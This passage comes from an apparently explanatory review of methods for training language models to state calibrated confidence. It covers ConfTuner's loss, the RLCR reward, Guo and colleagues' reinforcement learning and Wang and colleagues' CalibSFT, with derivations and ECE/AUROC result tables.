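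Multiplication and division questions have one right answer each, so answer probability no longer had that handicap, and low scores matched GPT-3's low accuracy. Both probability scores beat even a constant rating of 18%, which would have had an error of 14.6, but stated numbers did not. On the first set, stated numbers did only slightly better than a constant rating of 58% would have (24.4), so much of their advantage there came from being closer to GPT-3's overall accuracy.

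Transfer was worse when the model was trained on multiplication and division instead. The error of its stated numbers on questions with several answers was 36.3, compared with 22.0 with the original training set. Few of the new training examples had targets above 50%, but most of the test questions called for ratings that high. Lin and colleagues also suspect that the trained model wrote only numbers it had seen as targets.

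Fine-tuning may not have taught GPT-3 much about its own accuracy. With 50 examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the model was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned version, although this test used a weighted average of the five most probable rating tokens instead of a written rating. Lin and colleagues take this as tentative evidence that the relevant information was already in the model.

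### A loss that needs no target ratings

Using the success rate for a type of question as the target gives easy and hard questions of that type the same rating. Lin and colleagues note that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low target because GPT-3 fails most multiplications of two-digit numbers. *ConfTuner* avoids this by training only on whether each answer was correct. For ratings from 0 to N, its loss is

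loss = Σ over ratings i of qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

where qᵢ is the probability of the token for rating i, and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each possible rating contributes its squared error, weighted by how likely the model is to write it.

Suppose the model is right two thirds of the time on questions like the current one. A rating of 100% has a squared error of 0 when the answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so its expected error is 0.333. The expected error is 0.277 for a rating of 90%, 0.222 for 67% and 0.250 for 50%. For any success rate s and rating p,

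expected error = s × (1 − p)² + (1 − s) × p² = s × (1 − s) + (p − s)²

The first term in the last expression does not depend on the rating, and the second is zero only when p equals s. The loss is therefore smallest when the model puts all its probability on the available rating closest to its success rate. A model that wrote "100%" two thirds of the time and "0%" otherwise would have the right rating-token average, but its expected loss would be 0.444.

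The proof shows which rating is best but does not guarantee that training will find it. To test the method, the researchers trained three open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of factual questions that take several steps to answer. They also tested the models on four datasets not used in training: GSM8K, TriviaQA, StrategyQA and TruthfulQA. The table shows results before and after training, with the results for these four datasets averaged.

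| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, unfamiliar datasets | AUROC, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

ECE fell and AUROC rose in all 12 combinations of model and unfamiliar dataset, though sometimes only slightly. The improvement in AUROC matters most because recalibration could not have produced it. Transfer still depended on the training questions. After training on GSM8K's arithmetic problems instead, Llama had an AUROC of 0.655 on HotpotQA, lower than the 0.688 it had without any training.

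Llama's trained ratings were better calibrated than P(True) from the original model, with an average ECE of 0.108 compared with 0.343 over all five datasets. But the paper reports no training or recalibration for P(True), so this is not a like-for-like comparison. On the four unfamiliar datasets, training raised the ratings' average AUROC to 0.658, the same as P(True) from the original model.

Another experiment suggests that much of the information used in the trained ratings was already in Llama before training. The researchers left Llama unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its final-layer activations. Over the five datasets, the classifier had an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, compared with 0.674 and 0.108 for *ConfTuner*. Llama's original ratings had an AUROC of 0.592.

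### Rewards for calibrated ratings

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers and ratings, and training makes replies with higher rewards more likely. A reward for correct answers alone does little for the ratings. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, compare five methods that also reward calibration. One of them, RLCR, subtracts the squared error of the rating c from the reward for correctness z:

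reward = z − (c − z)²

A correct answer rated at 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. At 10% confidence, the rewards are 0.19 and −0.01. If a model has success rate s and states confidence c, its expected reward is s² − (c − s)². It therefore does best by stating a confidence of s and by getting more answers right.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use the same reward, written as 2c − c² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one. In their first evaluation, training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Rating every answer 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.23, so the trained ratings separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

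They then compared the method with several alternatives on five sets of factual questions.

| Method | ECE | Wrong answers rated above 50% | Exact-match accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.357 | 88.5% | 24.5% |
| P(True) | 0.340 | 39.7% | 24.4% |
| One temperature for all answers | 0.185 | 69.4% | 24.5% |
| Temperature that varies with the input | 0.166 | 53.4% | 24.5% |
| Supervised training on a continuous target | 0.226 | 7.3% | 21.1% |
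| Supervised training on four confidence levels | 0.204 | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.036 | 3.2% | 27.4% |

Reinforcement learning has the lowest ECE by a wide margin and is the only method that raised accuracy. The size of the drop in overconfident errors is less certain, because in another table the share of wrong answers with confidence above 50% is 34.9% after training. P(True) again got no training or recalibration. The recalibrated ratings are a fairer comparison, but the table omits AUROC and Platt scaling, which would have been a stronger test for a model that is usually wrong. All five datasets contain factual questions, so the results provide little evidence about mathematics or programming.

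### What changed inside the model

Guo and colleagues also compared the model's internals before and after training. Next-token probabilities changed mainly where the model writes its rating, and hardly at all during the reasoning. Before training, the model favoured high ratings for right and wrong answers alike. After training, its late layers shifted many wrong answers towards low ratings.

Guo and colleagues then used centered kernel alignment, which measures how similarly activations are arranged in two models. A value of 1 means the arrangements match. At the rating token, the value stayed close to 1 in every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence signal the model already had. The result is consistent with this, but similar arrangements don't by themselves show that the activations contained the signal. *ConfTuner*'s linear classifier is more direct evidence, although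 it comes from a different experiment.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A correct answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. This training changed the late layers much more. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of replies with a properly formatted final answer also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. Better formatting could therefore account for most or all of the gain.

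### Ratings that a model rarely tries

Reinforcement learning can reward a confidence rating only if the model writes it during training. Wang and colleagues sampled ten replies per mathematics question from three open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B). Fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly received high ratings.

They show that the training signal for each rating is proportional to its probability:

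signal for rating i = πᵢ × (expected reward for rating i − average expected reward)

Here πᵢ is the model's probability of writing rating i. Suppose the true success rate is 30%, and the model writes "0.95" with probability 0.99 and "0.30" with probability 0.01. The "0.30" rating has a lower expected squared error than "0.95" (0.21 compared with 0.63), but its signal is only 0.004. If the model were equally likely to write either rating, the signal for "0.30" would be 0.106, about 25 times as strong.

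The effect appeared in Qwen3-8B after RLCR training. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. During training with RLCR and two similar methods, both ECE and AUROC fell, with AUROC dropping from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. Yet in the final mathematics tests, the models trained with each of the three methods had a higher AUROC than the original model. AUROC may look worse during training because these methods discard questions whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong.

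Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The original model answers each question 50 times, and each reply gets a target rating:

target = 0.5 × success rate on the question + 0.5 × correctness of the reply

If 20 of the 50 replies are correct, the success rate is 0.40. Correct replies get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20, so the average target is still 0.40. The model learns to rate all 50 replies but to imitate the reasoning of only the correct ones.

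Wang and colleagues balanced the training targets, 61% of which had been exactly 0 or 1, by drawing 349 replies for each of 100 target values. They wanted the model to practise using the whole scale, so that reinforcement learning would have more ratings to try. Balancing greatly increased the variety of ratings, but it had little effect on calibration and slightly lowered AUROC, from 0.817 to 0.799.

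### Transfer from mathematics to other questions

All the training questions were mathematical. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on eight mathematics benchmarks and eight others, which were mostly factual questions with some reading comprehension and reasoning puzzles. The arrows show the change when CalibSFT comes before reinforcement learning.

| Training | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, other questions | AUROC, other questions |
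|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for correctness only | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 | 0.312 → 0.182 | 0.694 → 0.713 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 → 0.143 | 0.811 → 0.870 | 0.240 → 0.189 | 0.699 → 0.739 |
| CoCA | 0.200 → 0.185 | 0.807 → 0.856 | 0.241 → 0.189 | 0.668 → 0.712 |
| DCPO | 0.122 → 0.104 | 0.782 → 0.851 | 0.324 → 0.173 | 0.681 → 0.728 |
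| C3RL | 0.281 → 0.144 | 0.684 → 0.797 | 0.480 → 0.174 | 0.622 → 0.630 |

CalibSFT improved both metrics for all five methods on both groups of benchmarks, without lowering average accuracy. Repeating the RLCR and DCPO experiments with three random seeds gave similar results. On Gemma4-E2B, CalibSFT also lowered RLCR's average ECE over six benchmarks from 0.234 to 0.125.

CalibSFT lowered ECE more on unfamiliar kinds of questions than on mathematics, but it raised AUROC less, and the final ratings were still much less informative than those on mathematics. The models got about 45% of the non-mathematical questions right, so rating every answer at 45% would give a Brier score of about 0.25. All five methods did worse than that without CalibSFT (0.251 to 0.455) and slightly better with it (0.217 to 0.239). On mathematics, RLCR with CalibSFT had a Brier score of 0.128, compared with 0.22 for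 a constant rating equal to its accuracy.

On unfamiliar questions, CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence ratings worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how supervised training generalizes only to a limited extent. But in a smaller experiment with the same targets, they trained only on questions the model got right some of the time, and AUROC on the same kinds of unfamiliar questions was 0.678. The choice of examples or the amount of training may therefore matter as much as the type of training.

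Using more of the scale did not by itself make the ratings much more informative. On the non-mathematical questions, CalibSFT raised the effective number of confidence values that RLCR used (a count that gives less weight to rarely used values) from 7 to 73, but AUROC rose only from 0.694 to 0.713. On mathematics, training with steps of 0.05 gave almost the same AUROC as steps of 0.01 (0.861 and 0.863), while three verbal levels gave 0.796.

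Wang and colleagues report that CalibSFT improves the calibration of the model's written ratings and also of confidence taken from internal token probabilities or from agreement among samples. But their main comparisons include neither P(True) nor answer probability, so they don't show whether trained ratings would beat a probability score given the same training or recalibration. Lin and colleagues ran the only one of these four studies that trained P(True) alongside stated confidence, and which score did better depended on the questions.
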